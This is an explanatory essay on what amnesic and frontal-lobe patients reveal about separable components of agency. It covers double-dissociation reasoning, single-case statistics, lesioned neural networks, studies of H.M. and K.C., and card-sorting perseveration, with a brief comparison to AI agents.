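# What amnesia and frontal lobe patients reveal about the separable components of agency

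## How can brain damage show that an ability has parts?

Neuropsychology is the study of how brain damage changes what people can do. Strokes, tumours, infections, head injuries and operations destroy tissue in one part of the brain and leave the rest working. Survivors often lose one ability but keep others that seem closely related. Since the nineteenth century, neurologists and psychologists have used such losses to work out what the healthy mind consists of.

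People with severe amnesia and people with frontal lobe damage have both lost something they need to pursue goals and direct their own lives, but they seem to have lost different things. A person with severe amnesia may talk intelligently, reason through a puzzle and follow the rules of a game, but remember none of it a few hours later. A person with frontal lobe damage may remember the whole morning and do well on an intelligence test, yet be unable to manage an ordinary day, leaving errands half done and missing appointments.

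Agency here means the capacity to pursue goals over time by choosing actions, despite obstacles and distraction. A component of agency is an ability that a person can lose or lack while others stay largely intact.

Psychologists divide memory by what it holds and for how long. Working memory is the small amount of information a person holds in mind and uses over seconds, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Episodic memory is memory of events one has lived through, and semantic memory is knowledge of facts. Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new memories of facts and events. Psychologists distinguish memory from executive functions, which are the processes that direct behaviour towards goals. These include planning (working out a sequence of actions in advance by considering their consequences), inhibition (holding back a habitual or tempting response),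 switching between tasks, and goal maintenance (keeping a goal or rule in control of behaviour while doing other things).

Two brain regions recur in this research, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, review studies of people who have lost both hippocampi. These people still know facts about their lives, such as a home address or the name of a school, but cannot recall a detailed scene from any particular past moment. The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. Damage to its lower middle portion disrupts decision-making, emotion and social conduct. Two weeks after an iron bar pierced his prefrontal cortex in 1848, Phineas Gage could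 recall his visitors and several recent incidents.

Similar questions arise about artificial systems. A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time. A scaffold is software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools and stored notes. An AI agent is a model that uses a scaffold to work towards a goal with little human direction, for instance by running programs or using websites. Patients provide evidence about which components of agency are separable in humans, but separate evidence is needed to tell whether the same components are separable in AI agents.

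### From symptoms to parts

A patient who fails two tests after a stroke shows an association between two impairments. This doesn't establish that both tests draw on one ability, because two separate abilities may depend on neighbouring tissue, so that a single lesion (a region of damaged brain tissue) impairs both. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, a philosophical study of how neuropsychologists reason, gives this as the standard reason for distrusting associations. Lesions can also damage the connections between regions. Three tracts of nerve fibres connect the hippocampus with the lower middle prefrontal cortex, and McCormick and colleagues warn that a lesion in either region probably damages some of these connections too, which makes it hard to say what each region does by itself.

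A dissociation, in which one ability suffers and another survives, is by itself only weak evidence that the abilities depend on separate parts. Suppose two tasks draw on the same mental resource, of which a healthy person has 100 units. One task needs 30 units and the other needs 70. If an injury leaves a patient with 50, the patient will pass the easy task and fail the hard one, as if the injury had removed a part that only the hard task uses, although no such part exists. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this kind of pattern a resource artefact. His example, which Davies quotes, was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

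In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for what he called a double dissociation, in which one patient fails task A but passes task B, and another fails B but passes A. Differences in difficulty cannot easily explain this pattern. If A were simply harder than B, a patient too impaired to pass B should fail A as well.

Brenda Milner found a clear instance among surgical patients at the Montreal Neurological Institute. Surgeons there had removed parts of one lobe to treat epilepsy and other disorders, and they drew diagrams of what they had taken out, so that in the years before brain scanners Milner knew where the damage was. She gave the patients a fluency test, in which they wrote down as many words as they could beginning with a given letter in five minutes, and a test of verbal recall. Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, reprints the group means:

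| Measure | Left temporal removal | Left frontal removal | Right frontal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 57.6 | 35.4 | 56.8 |
| Recall score | 12.4 | 18.9 | 17.1 |
| Average IQ | 115.3 | 115.3 | 108.0 |

The left frontal patients produced about 60 percent as many words as the others but recalled verbal material normally. The left temporal patients were fluent but recalled it poorly. The two groups had the same average IQ, so a general difference in intelligence cannot explain these results. Losing frontal tissue is not enough to explain them either, because the right frontal patients did well on both tests. Kolb tested one left frontal patient who was a professor of botany with a superior verbal IQ. The professor wrote a few words, sat silent for some minutes and said he could not think of any more.

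The double dissociation shows that fluency and recall differ in at least one ability they require, but it doesn't identify that ability. To do well on a fluency test, a person has to know words, search for them by first letter (an unusual way to look for a word), keep to the rule and avoid repeats. Milner's left frontal patients had normal word knowledge, so their difficulty could lie in any of the other requirements. A later experiment narrowed the possibilities a little. Patients with right frontal removals, asked to invent abstract doodles for five minutes, drew few designs and kept returning to similar ones. The missing ability may therefore have more to do with producing things unprompted than with language, and the side of the damage may determine which kind of material is affected.

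Double dissociations have still overturned theories. In the 1960s most psychologists held that information reaches long-term memory only by passing through short-term memory. The amnesic patient H.M., whose short-term memory was normal, fitted this theory, but the patient K.F. did not. After a head injury damaged his left parietal lobe, K.F. could repeat only the first of two digits he heard, yet he learned new word pairs as well as other people. Shallice recalled telling his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, when she first described the case, that it was "theoretically impossible". According to Davies, the two cases together moved opinion towards a theory in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

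### When a low score is low enough

Much of the evidence comes from single patients, whom researchers compare with a small group of healthy controls. The controls' mean and standard deviation are then only rough estimates of what healthy people do, and a comparison that ignores the roughness will find too many impairments. John Crawford and David Howell published the usual correction in 1998. For a patient's score x, and n controls with mean M and standard deviation S,

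t = (x − M) / (S × √((n + 1)/n)).

The square root accounts for both how much one healthy person differs from the true average and how far the controls' mean is from that average. Take 16 controls with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a patient who scores 75. The numerator is −25, and the denominator is 10 × √(17/16), or about 10.31. So t is about −2.43, with n − 1 = 15 degrees of freedom, which means about 1.4 percent of healthy people would score that low. A naive calculation that treats the patient as 2.5 standard deviations below a perfectly known mean gives 0.6 percent. With five controls and otherwise the same numbers, the t-based estimate rises to about 4 percent.

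A dissociation requires more than an abnormal score on one task and a normal score on another. If the cut-off for "impaired" is 80, a patient who scores 79 on one task and 81 on the other counts as impaired on only the first, but this is due to chance. Crawford and colleagues therefore proposed that researchers also test whether the gap between the patient's two scores is significantly larger than the gaps healthy people show between the same tasks.

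Two patients can show significant and opposite differences between two tasks even when both tasks depend on a single resource. Suppose scores on the first task stay at 95 percent until fewer than 40 units of the resource remain, then drop to 10, while scores on the second fall in proportion to the resource. Ann has 70 units left and scores 95 and 70. Ben has 30 left and scores 10 and 30. Ann does better on the first task than on the second and Ben does the reverse, but they differ only in how much of the resource they have lost. Ann scores higher than Ben on both tasks, which is the sign that a single resource produced the pattern.

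Shallice's stricter requirement, that each patient outperform the other on one of the tasks, deals with this. If having more of a resource never makes performance worse, differences in that single resource cannot produce this pattern. The patient who does better on one task must have more of the resource, and so cannot do worse on the other. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023), on perception experiments, proves this formally. Milner's groups meet the requirement, since the temporal patients did better on fluency (57.6 to 35.4) and the frontal patients did better on recall (18.9 to 12.4).

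### What the inference assumes

Inferring the structure of a healthy mind from a damaged one requires some assumptions, which Alfonso Caramazza made explicit in the 1980s. One is that people's minds had the same structure before the damage and differed at most in how well each part worked. Another is that damage removes or weakens parts but adds none, so the undamaged parts keep working as they did before. Both assume that the mind has somewhat independent parts.

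Patients often find ways around a deficit. Davies points out that this need not contradict the assumption that damage adds nothing, since a patient may be using intact parts in a new way. But workarounds do make a normal score ambiguous, because a patient may pass a memory test using either the ability it targets or some other ability.

It is harder to establish that patients were similar before the damage. Some researchers who model reading propose that healthy people differ in how much they rely on two mental routes, one that goes directly from letters to sound and another that passes through meaning. The same lesion to the meaning route would then severely impair one person's reading of irregular words and leave another's intact. Critics object that nobody can check how much a patient relied on each route before the injury. Differences in ability are easier to demonstrate. MacPherson,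 Healy and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions*, studied 86 patients and estimated their intelligence before the damage from how well they could read irregular words aloud. That estimate predicted their scores on executive tests after adjusting for age and the severity of the lesion. Some of what looks like a frontal deficit in a given patient may therefore predate the damage.

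Caramazza also concluded that researchers should not average over patients, which many of his colleagues resisted. If half of a group has lost one part of an ability and the other half has lost another, the mean shows a mild loss of both, although no patient in the group has that pattern. Milner's table consists of group means, but her patients' lesions were well documented and similar in kind, unlike those in most groups of people with strokes or head injuries.

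### Could one process produce the pattern?

The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner raised a more general objection in 1988, and returned to it in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). A test score reflects a mental process only indirectly, because some function of unknown shape turns how efficiently the process works into a score. Kadlec and van Rooij express the argument in symbols in *Beyond Existence* (2003). If two tasks depend on a single process p, the scores are t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p). If each function is monotonic, meaning that it only ever rises or only ever falls, then as p changes, the two scores must either always move together or always move in opposite directions.

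If one task gets easier as a process weakens and another gets harder, scores on the two tasks will always move in opposite directions. One patient can then do better than another on task A and worse on task B, even though both tasks depend on a single process. Dunn and Kirsner therefore asked for a more demanding pattern, which they called reversed association. The two scores must rise together somewhere in the data, and one must rise while the other falls somewhere else. For example, three patients might score 40 on both tasks, 60 on both tasks, and 80 on task A but 30 on task B. A single process can't produce all three results if each task's score is a monotonic function of that process.

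How much this extra demand matters for patient studies depends on whether brain damage ever improves performance. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (2026) argues that the demand is necessary only when researchers do not know which direction on a scale means better functioning. If they do know, an ordinary double dissociation with a crossing is enough. Kadlec and van Rooij reach the same result for cases where all the relations run in the same direction. That assumption seems fair for most tests of memory and executive function, since losing brain tissue seldom improves recall. In one exception, MacPherson and colleagues' frontal patients did slightly better than healthy people on a test of perception, but the difference means little because nearly everyone in both groups scored close to the maximum.

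Kadlec and van Rooij also corrected Dunn and Kirsner's claim that a reversed association requires processes that vary independently of each other. Suppose a score is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, and p₂ always equals −p₁². The score is then p₁ − p₁², which is 0.16 when p₁ is 0.2, rises to 0.25 at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at 0.9. The score rises and then falls even though p₂ always decreases as p₁ increases, and higher values of either process add to the score. If scores on a second task simply rise with p₁, the two tasks together show a reversed association. A pattern of scores can thus show that more than one process is involved without showing that a person could lose one and keep the other.

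### Damaged networks

Computer simulations supplied the most concrete challenge to the view that the mind is a collection of self-contained modules, each with its own job. A connectionist network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, joined by connections whose strengths change as researchers train it on examples. Researchers can then delete some of the connections and compare the network's errors with those of patients. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) used a network that read words to challenge the modular view.

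Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a neural network trained to read 40 words, some concrete and some abstract. Letters fed into a layer of ten hidden units, these fed into 98 units that stood for features of meaning, and meaning led to pronunciation. A further group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and adjusted a rough first output towards an exact meaning. No part of the network was reserved for either kind of word. Even so, deleting a fifth of the connections from the letters to the hidden units badly impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Deleting 70 percent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units hurt concrete words more. Real patients show both patterns. One patient, C.A.V., read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while another, P.W., read 13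 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones.

Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract words, so during training the clean-up units came to support them strongly. Abstract words get less help from these units and depend more on the direct path from the letters.

A researcher who saw only the scores might have wrongly concluded that Plaut's network had one module for abstract words and another for concrete words. Bullinaria thinks the dispute is largely about the word "module", since the two damaged sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. That seems right. The network had two separable parts, but they did not correspond to the two tasks. Likewise for agency, finding one patient who cannot plan and another who cannot remember would be good evidence of at least two parts, but much poorer evidence that one is a planner and the other a memory.

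Other simulations produce double dissociations without any difference in the site of damage. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argued that apparent double dissociations can be just the two tails of a bell curve. If one uniform network is damaged at random often enough, a few copies will be much worse at one task than the other, and a few will show the opposite pattern. Kim Plunkett and a colleague later measured how often this happened in a network that produced plurals and past tenses. They damaged copies of it 13,720 times, deleting a random one percent of the connections each time. Regular verbs survived while irregular verbs collapsed in 126 copies, and the reverse happened in one.

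Davies calculates from these figures that two damaged copies picked at random would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. That would make chance an unlikely explanation if neuropsychologists picked patients at random, but they see many patients over the years and write up the remarkable ones. Similarly, anyone who searched all 13,720 copies would find such a pair. A double dissociation based on two famous cases from decades of practice is therefore weaker evidence than the same pattern in two ordinary groups of patients.

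Bullinaria offers a partial defence of the traditional inference. Many of the early counterexamples came from networks so small that individual units acted as modules. In networks with tens or hundreds of times more hidden units than the task needs, the double dissociations between regular and irregular items disappeared, leaving a single dissociation in which regular items withstood damage better. But Bullinaria also found that general damage to a large uniform network can produce a strong double dissociation when irregular items are much more frequent than regular ones, as they tend to be in natural languages.

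In 1988 Shallice acknowledged that several kinds of system without modules would produce double dissociations. One was the visual field, where one patient may be blind at one spot and another patient at a different spot, though no one supposes that each spot has its own module. He doubted then, seven years before Plaut's simulation, that two lesions in a properly distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) addressed the general worry that patients reveal little about systems with blurred internal boundaries. They used network models of two parts of the spelling process, each with blurred boundaries inside it, to argue that damage would still be informative about such systems.

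Davies treats a double dissociation as evidence to be weighed like any other in science, which seems right. Its weight depends on how much more likely it is to occur if the ability has two parts than if it has one. If it is ten times more likely, it turns even odds into ten to one in favour of two parts. But if other evidence had already put the odds at fifty to one against two parts, they fall only to five to one against, and a single part is still more likely.

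The location of the damage can strengthen the evidence for separate mechanisms. Teuber's original definition required the two patients to have lesions in different sites, but later researchers dropped this condition because they were studying the mind and not the brain. Despite their scepticism, Plunkett and his colleague accept that the case is stronger when the lesions do not overlap. In Milner's patients, opposite deficits went with damage in different places, a pattern that random damage to a uniform system would give no reason to expect.

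### Who gets tested

All of these methods require patients who can complete the tests. MacPherson and colleagues screened one London hospital's records of 164 people with damage confined to one frontal lobe and excluded 78. Of those, 60 had few or no test results because they could not cope with the test battery, and most of the 60 had very large lesions. More than a third of the people screened were therefore missing from the results for a reason closely tied to what the researchers wanted to measure. The remaining patients' lesions ranged widely in severity, but few were very severe.

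Nickels, Howard and Best (2012) argue in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* that the choice of sample limits the theoretical claims a study can support. In frontal patients, for example, large lesions tend to impair several abilities together. If a study excludes patients with large lesions, a higher proportion of its sample will have a narrow loss, and agency will look more separable than it is across the whole range of patients.

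Entry rules can have the same effect. MacPherson and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored below the fifth percentile on a test of general intelligence, and anyone with gross problems of language, perception or movement. Such rules are sensible in a study of executive tests, because a patient who cannot follow the instructions will fail for reasons unrelated to executive function. But when a frontal patient in the literature has a normal intelligence score, the researchers may have required one for entry to the study.

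## What can people still do when they cannot form new memories?

In 1953 William Scoville, a neurosurgeon in Hartford, Connecticut, operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. Researchers called him H.M. in the scientific literature until his death in 2008. He had been having more than 50 generalised convulsions a year and many smaller attacks every day, despite nearly toxic drug doses. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side. The large seizures fell to one every two or three years, but the operation left H.M. with severe and permanent anterograde amnesia.

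*Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) described his condition 14 years after his operation. He did not recognise neighbours and family friends who had got to know him since then. He always underestimated his age and could only guess at the date. His memories of school and his early jobs seemed unchanged, though he was vague about the two years before the operation. During a stay in a research hospital, he rang for the nurse on three nights and asked, with many apologies, where he was and how he had got there.

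His intelligence did not suffer. His IQ was 104 shortly before the operation and 118 nine years after it, probably because he was having fewer small attacks, which had sometimes occurred twelve times in a two-hour testing session. When he took the second IQ test, he also scored 64 on a memory scale, which is grossly abnormal. He could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, a low span for someone of his intelligence but better than he had managed before surgery. Another patient who became amnesic after a temporal lobe operation, a civil engineer known as P.B., could repeat nine digits and do complicated mental arithmetic. Working memory can therefore survive when a person can form almost no lasting memories.

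H.M. had to find a face in each of 44 rough black-and-white patterns and judge its sex and age. He got 40 right, more than any of the eight healthy people of his age who took the test. But he could not recognise photographs of new faces two minutes after seeing them if he had done another task in between.

He could also learn movements. In a study reported in 1962, Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, which makes the pencil seem to go the wrong way. He improved over three days, although he did not remember doing it before. This ability is common among amnesic patients. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues gave 28 of them a rotor pursuit task, in which a person tries to keep a pointer on a moving target. Some had damage to the inner temporal lobes and others to the basal forebrain, a region further forward, and all 28 learned normally.

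### Learning a route

Maze experiments in the 1960s tested how well H.M. could learn a sequence. The maze was a wooden board of metal bolt-heads with an unmarked correct path across it. H.M. moved a stylus from one bolt to the next and heard a click whenever he made a mistake. The full path had 28 choice points, and healthy people of similar age and intelligence mastered it in fewer than 25 trials. H.M. did not improve in 215 trials over three days.

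In 1966 Milner and colleagues covered most of the maze board to find out whether H.M. could learn a route short enough to hold in mind all at once. With eight choice points, he made little progress in 125 trials. They then covered more of the board, and after 155 trials he completed three perfect runs in a row. When they retested him after gaps of up to six days, he relearned the route much faster than he had first learned it, but he never ran it perfectly on the first try. After the last of these tests he went back to the eight-choice maze for 25 trials, and his practice on the shorter route did not help him.

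H.M. did not always master tasks that fitted his immediate span. He practised a maze by touch, with his hand behind a curtain, on a path with only five choice points. The number of errors fell on nearly every one of ten days, but in 300 trials he never managed three perfect runs in a row. Healthy people had mastered the full-length maze, twice as long, in about 30 trials. He seems to have needed a short route to learn anything, but even then his learning was extremely slow and sometimes incomplete.

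He did learn something about the task. Before trial 81, the examiner asked what the stylus, a ballpoint pen, was for, and he said it was for writing. Ten trials later he said it was for tracing the right route with the fewest mistakes. He still thought he had done only "a few" trials, and he guessed that the five-choice route had 23 turns or, on other occasions, 36. Milner and her colleagues suspected that this slight learning depended on tissue the operation had spared.

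### Facts without events, habits without knowledge

Kent Cochrane, known as K.C., lost more of his past than H.M. did. He was 30 when a motorcycle accident in 1981 injured his brain. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) reviews nearly three decades of research with him and reports the postmortem examination of his brain. K.C. could not recall a single event from his life, from before or after the accident, but he kept most of the factual knowledge he had acquired before it. By looking repeatedly at photographs from the manufacturing plant where he had worked for three years, he relearned the names of co-workers and the technical terms for equipment. But he could say nothing about his own experience with these people, even when he was in the picture.

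K.C. had an average IQ and performed normally on tests of working memory and abstract reasoning, though he was poor at producing words on request. His right hippocampus was 91 percent smaller than those of healthy people his age and his left was 83 percent smaller. He also had damage in the left frontal and occipital lobes. Because his injuries were so widespread, it is hard to trace any one of his losses to one region. The abilities he kept are easier to interpret because, as Gao and colleagues point out, badly damaged tissue is unlikely to be critical for something a patient can still do.

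With enough repetition, some amnesic people can learn complicated work. *Complex Learning in Organic Amnesia* (1989) describes a patient, H.D., who was extremely slow at first and needed many hints, but eventually did a complex job accurately in a real workplace, about as fast as experienced employees. She could do this without remembering her training. However, patients who learn this way tend to do much worse after even small changes between training and test, so her job had to stay much the same.

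The patient E.P. showed how little awareness such learning may require. A viral brain infection in 1992 had destroyed most of the inner part of both his temporal lobes. In a study published in 2005, Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire repeatedly showed him eight pairs of objects, with the same object in each pair always correct. Healthy people learn the correct objects within a few sessions. E.P. needed many weeks, but he came to choose correctly most of the time, even though he could not describe the task or the objects at the start of any session. When the researchers mixed up the 16 objects and asked him to sort the correct ones from the others, he did far worse, because his habit worked only in the original arrangement. H.M. had failed to learn a similar task in a study in the late 1990s, so patients may differ in how readily they form such habits, or some may need much longer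 training.

### The Tower of Hanoi

For years, textbooks gave a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi as evidence that people with amnesia can learn new ways of thinking as well as new movements. A stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player must first move all the others to the spare peg, and afterwards must move them again to put them on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

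M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three discs therefore take at least 7 moves and five take at least 31.

Neal Cohen and Suzanne Corkin reported in 1981 that H.M. had learned the puzzle, improving from day to day while denying that he had ever seen it. Psychologists took this to mean that solving the puzzle was a procedural skill, like mirror drawing, which a person acquires by practice and shows in performance. If so, people with amnesia could get better at solving a problem over days without remembering anything about it.

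Two later studies undermined this claim. In 2001 Xu and Corkin reported that H.M. and another severely amnesic patient could not learn the puzzle. *The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia* (Winter, Broman and colleagues, 2001) described a patient with hippocampal damage, M.S., who improved normally within each day's session but made poor progress from one day to the next. He later solved the puzzle by using the odd-even rule, a strategy he came up with spontaneously. Under this rule, the smallest disc goes first to the destination peg if the stack has an odd number of discs, and to the spare peg if it has an even number.

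Winter and colleagues concluded that M.S. had been searching for explicit solutions. Each day he discovered something useful about the puzzle, and by the next day he had forgotten it. They recommended against testing procedural learning with puzzles that can be solved by a rule, because improvement may come from working out the rule. M.S. was a single patient, and his amnesia was milder than H.M.'s. But together with H.M.'s failure, his case makes Tower of Hanoi results poor evidence that amnesic people can build up a problem-solving skill over days. The results better support the idea that a person can work out a strategy and then forget it.

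### Learning from wins and losses

People also have to learn which of their choices turn out well. The Iowa Gambling Task tests this with four decks of cards. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. Players know neither the sizes of the losses nor how often they come, and have to find out by choosing cards. In the original version the decks worked like this:

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
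|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players sample all four decks and gradually come to prefer the good ones, C and D. An earlier study found that six people with amnesia from hippocampal damage never developed this preference, but it left ten seconds between choices, long enough for them to forget the last result. In another study, which had no delay, a single amnesic patient learned normally. *Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making* (Gupta and Duff, 2009) therefore tested five patients with hippocampal damage both with six seconds between choices and with no delay. None came to prefer the good decks in either condition, while healthy people of the same age, sex and education did in both.

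The patients did not prefer the bad decks either, unlike people with damage to the lower middle prefrontal cortex, who tend to choose the decks with large wins and larger losses. The hippocampal patients also reacted to the results. According to McCormick and colleagues, measurements of the skin's electrical conductance showed that these patients sweated slightly before making choices and after wins and losses, whereas the prefrontal patients showed hardly any such changes.

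Rubin, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, suggest that the hippocampal patients simply switched decks after a loss. This strategy cannot distinguish good decks from bad ones in the original version. A player using it will take about two cards at a time from A or C, where half the cards carry a loss, and about ten from B or D, where one in ten does. If the player is equally likely to move to any of the other decks, half the cards will come from the bad decks. To do better, the player has to keep track of each deck's wins and losses over far more choices than working memory can hold.

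At least for K.C., forgetting explains poor performance on the Iowa task better than recklessness does. Someone who cannot imagine the future may not care about it, so Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, in *No evidence of risk taking or impulsive behaviour in a person*, tested whether K.C. was reckless. They used a card game that did not require him to remember earlier rounds. Players could stop the dealer at any time and won if they then held the winning card, with a bigger prize for holding fewer cards. The dealer added cards in one condition and removed them in the other. A player who likes risk would stop with few cards in both conditions, and an impulsive player would stop early in both. K.C. did neither.

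Some patients with amnesia do learn the task. *Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) discusses S.L., the patient who had learned without a delay. He had profound amnesia after a stroke, but over three weekly sessions he played at least as well as healthy people, even though the researchers changed which decks were good between sessions. He remembered nothing of the earlier sessions and did not recognise the examiner. Two of the eleven patients in the study with the ten-second delay also came to prefer the good decks. All six with hippocampal damage failed, so these two must have been among the five with basal forebrain damage. S.L. is a real exception, but he is one patient, and the group results suggest that most people with hippocampal damage would fail.

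People with amnesia retain simpler lessons about good and bad more reliably. A patient known as Boswell, who had one of the most severe amnesias on record, met people who were consistently pleasant, neutral or unpleasant to him. He later had no memory of any of them. But when researchers showed him their photographs, each beside a stranger's, and asked whom he liked better, he picked the pleasant person almost 80 percent of the time and almost never the unpleasant one. Turnbull and colleagues point out that such cases involve people or things that are uniformly good or bad. By contrast, most of the hippocampal patients could not learn that a deck with frequent large wins was a bad choice overall.

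### Within one span of attention

A person who forgets everything as soon as his attention moves on can still do some everyday activities. H.M. worked on two or more crosswords a day, and Skotko (2004) reports that well-educated judges rated his answers as appropriate. A crossword can be solved one small problem at a time, and the words already filled in stay on the page, so someone who forgets what he was doing can look back and carry on. H.M.'s job also made it easy to resume. After his father died, he worked on weekdays at a rehabilitation centre, on tasks such as mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard display frames, where a half-filled frame makes the next step obvious. After six months he could not describe the place, the work or the route there.

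H.M. could keep something in mind for longer by concentrating on it. Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he still remembered it 15 minutes later. He had been repeating to himself an elaborate scheme of sums that connected the digits. When she changed the subject, he soon forgot the number, the scheme and that she had asked him to remember anything.

Some abilities suffer even without an interruption. In a study that Rubin and colleagues describe, people looked at a scene while listening to a short story about two characters. When both characters were women, healthy listeners tended to take "she" to mean the one mentioned first. Patients with hippocampal damage had trouble using the order of mention, although they had heard the names only moments earlier. A person with amnesia may therefore follow a conversation less well than they appear to.

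H.M.'s journey to Boston in 1966 shows the effect of an interruption on a goal. His mother was in hospital after a minor operation, and he had visited her that morning for the third time in a week. During the drive he did not remember the visits, but he felt uneasy and wondered whether something was wrong with one of his parents. Milner and colleagues explained the situation several times and told him he could telephone home whenever he wished. Gradually the unease faded, and he no longer seemed to know why he should call. The next day he was unaware that anyone in his family had been ill. He had lost the reason for calling, although nothing had prevented the call and he had not decided against it.

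H.M. could hold on to a goal when his surroundings kept reminding him of it. After his father's death, an uncle took some of the guns that H.M. had kept in his room for many years and often talked about. H.M. found them missing, and one evening he rushed out of the house in anger. He calmed down only when the guns were returned. He remembered from before his operation that he owned them, and each time he entered the room he could see that they were gone.

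Memory loss may not explain all of H.M.'s dependence on others. Scoville had also removed the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, on both sides. H.M. rarely mentioned being hungry, even when his meals were late, and did not complain about electric shocks that healthy people found painful. Milner and her colleagues argued that changes in drive or initiative could not explain his forgetfulness. That seems right, but such changes could still have made him more passive. But according to Rubin and colleagues, patients whose damage is mostly confined to the hippocampus also often cannot live independently, hold a full-time job or manage their money, and they make only a few close new friends in the decades after their injury.

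### Are people with amnesia agents?

The philosophers Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett argued in 2010 that to be an agent, a person must think of herself as existing over time, with a past she can remember and a future she can imagine. Without this, they held, she cannot make plans, commit to them or later act on them. On this view, a person like K.C., who could not recall his past or imagine events in his future, lacks something that agency requires.

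Carl Craver, a philosopher who took part in several of the studies of K.C., argued in 2012 that people with episodic amnesia remain selves and agents, with much of their agency intact. He considered how much of a self survives without episodic memory to be partly an empirical question. K.C. knew what sort of person he was. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he agreed mostly with statements that were positive about the past or oriented towards the future, and seldom with ones that tied him to the present. When he had to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, he valued the later reward much as other people do. He justified each of his answers to moral dilemmas by saying that the good of the many outweighs the good of the few.

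These results are strong evidence that people can care about the future without being able to relive the past or picture what lies ahead. Gao and colleagues note that K.C. may have reached his choices differently from healthy people, but choices based on general knowledge and stable preferences are still choices. However, the tests presented all the options at once, and K.C. did not have to carry out his choices. They show that he could take the future into account when deciding, but not whether he could remember to act on a decision a week later. Gerrans and Kennett have the stronger case on that part of agency, as H.M.'s forgotten telephone call illustrates.

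K.C. and H.M. may have relied on values and knowledge they acquired while their memories worked, but a person can also learn a great deal about the world with very poor memory for events. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi were damaged at birth or in childhood. They had attended mainstream schools, learned to read and write, and acquired a normal store of facts. However, they needed reminders about appointments and could not reliably describe their day.

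Stable values can make a person's behaviour consistent without any memory of earlier decisions, because the same values lead him to act in the same way each time. H.M. was courteous to everyone he met, and he told Corkin he was glad that what his doctors had learned from him had helped other people. A plan with several steps is harder, because a person who does not know whether he has taken the first step cannot tell whether to take the second. H.M. could manage such a plan only if he finished it before his attention moved on, if the work itself showed how far he had got, or if someone else kept track for him.

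## Why do some frontal lobe patients know the goal and fail to pursue it?

On the way to Boston, H.M. forgot why he should telephone home, so he did not call. Some people with frontal lobe damage also fail to do what they meant to do, but they remember it and can explain it when asked.

Brenda Milner found an early example with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The cards differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The player places each card under one of four key cards and has to discover the sorting rule by trial and error, because the examiner says only whether each choice was right or wrong. After ten correct choices in a row, the examiner changes the rule without announcing it, for example from colour to shape. Healthy people notice that colour has stopped working and try something else. Milner reported in 1963 that patients who had lost tissue from the upper outer part of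 a frontal lobe tended to keep sorting by colour while the examiner told them they were wrong, a behaviour psychologists call perseveration. Some patients even said that a choice was wrong as they made it. According to Kolb, most researchers had believed until then that the frontal lobes did not play a key role in cognition.

People with hippocampal damage usually pass this test, and H.M. did well on it. The examiner says whether each card was sorted correctly, so a person needs to remember only the current rule and the last few results, which working memory can hold. Milner's frontal patients did poorly on the test even though they could recall verbal material normally. Giving up a rule that no longer works therefore seems to depend on something other than forming lasting memories.

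However, card sorting is an unreliable way to detect frontal damage. A person can fail because they don't work out the rule, lose track of it, or keep following the old rule after it changes. *Neuropsychology of prefrontal cortex*, a review article, notes that the test sometimes fails to distinguish people with frontal lesions from healthy people or from people with lesions elsewhere. The review also describes the test as more sensitive to damage in the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex than to damage on the underside.

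### Sound advice and a ruined life

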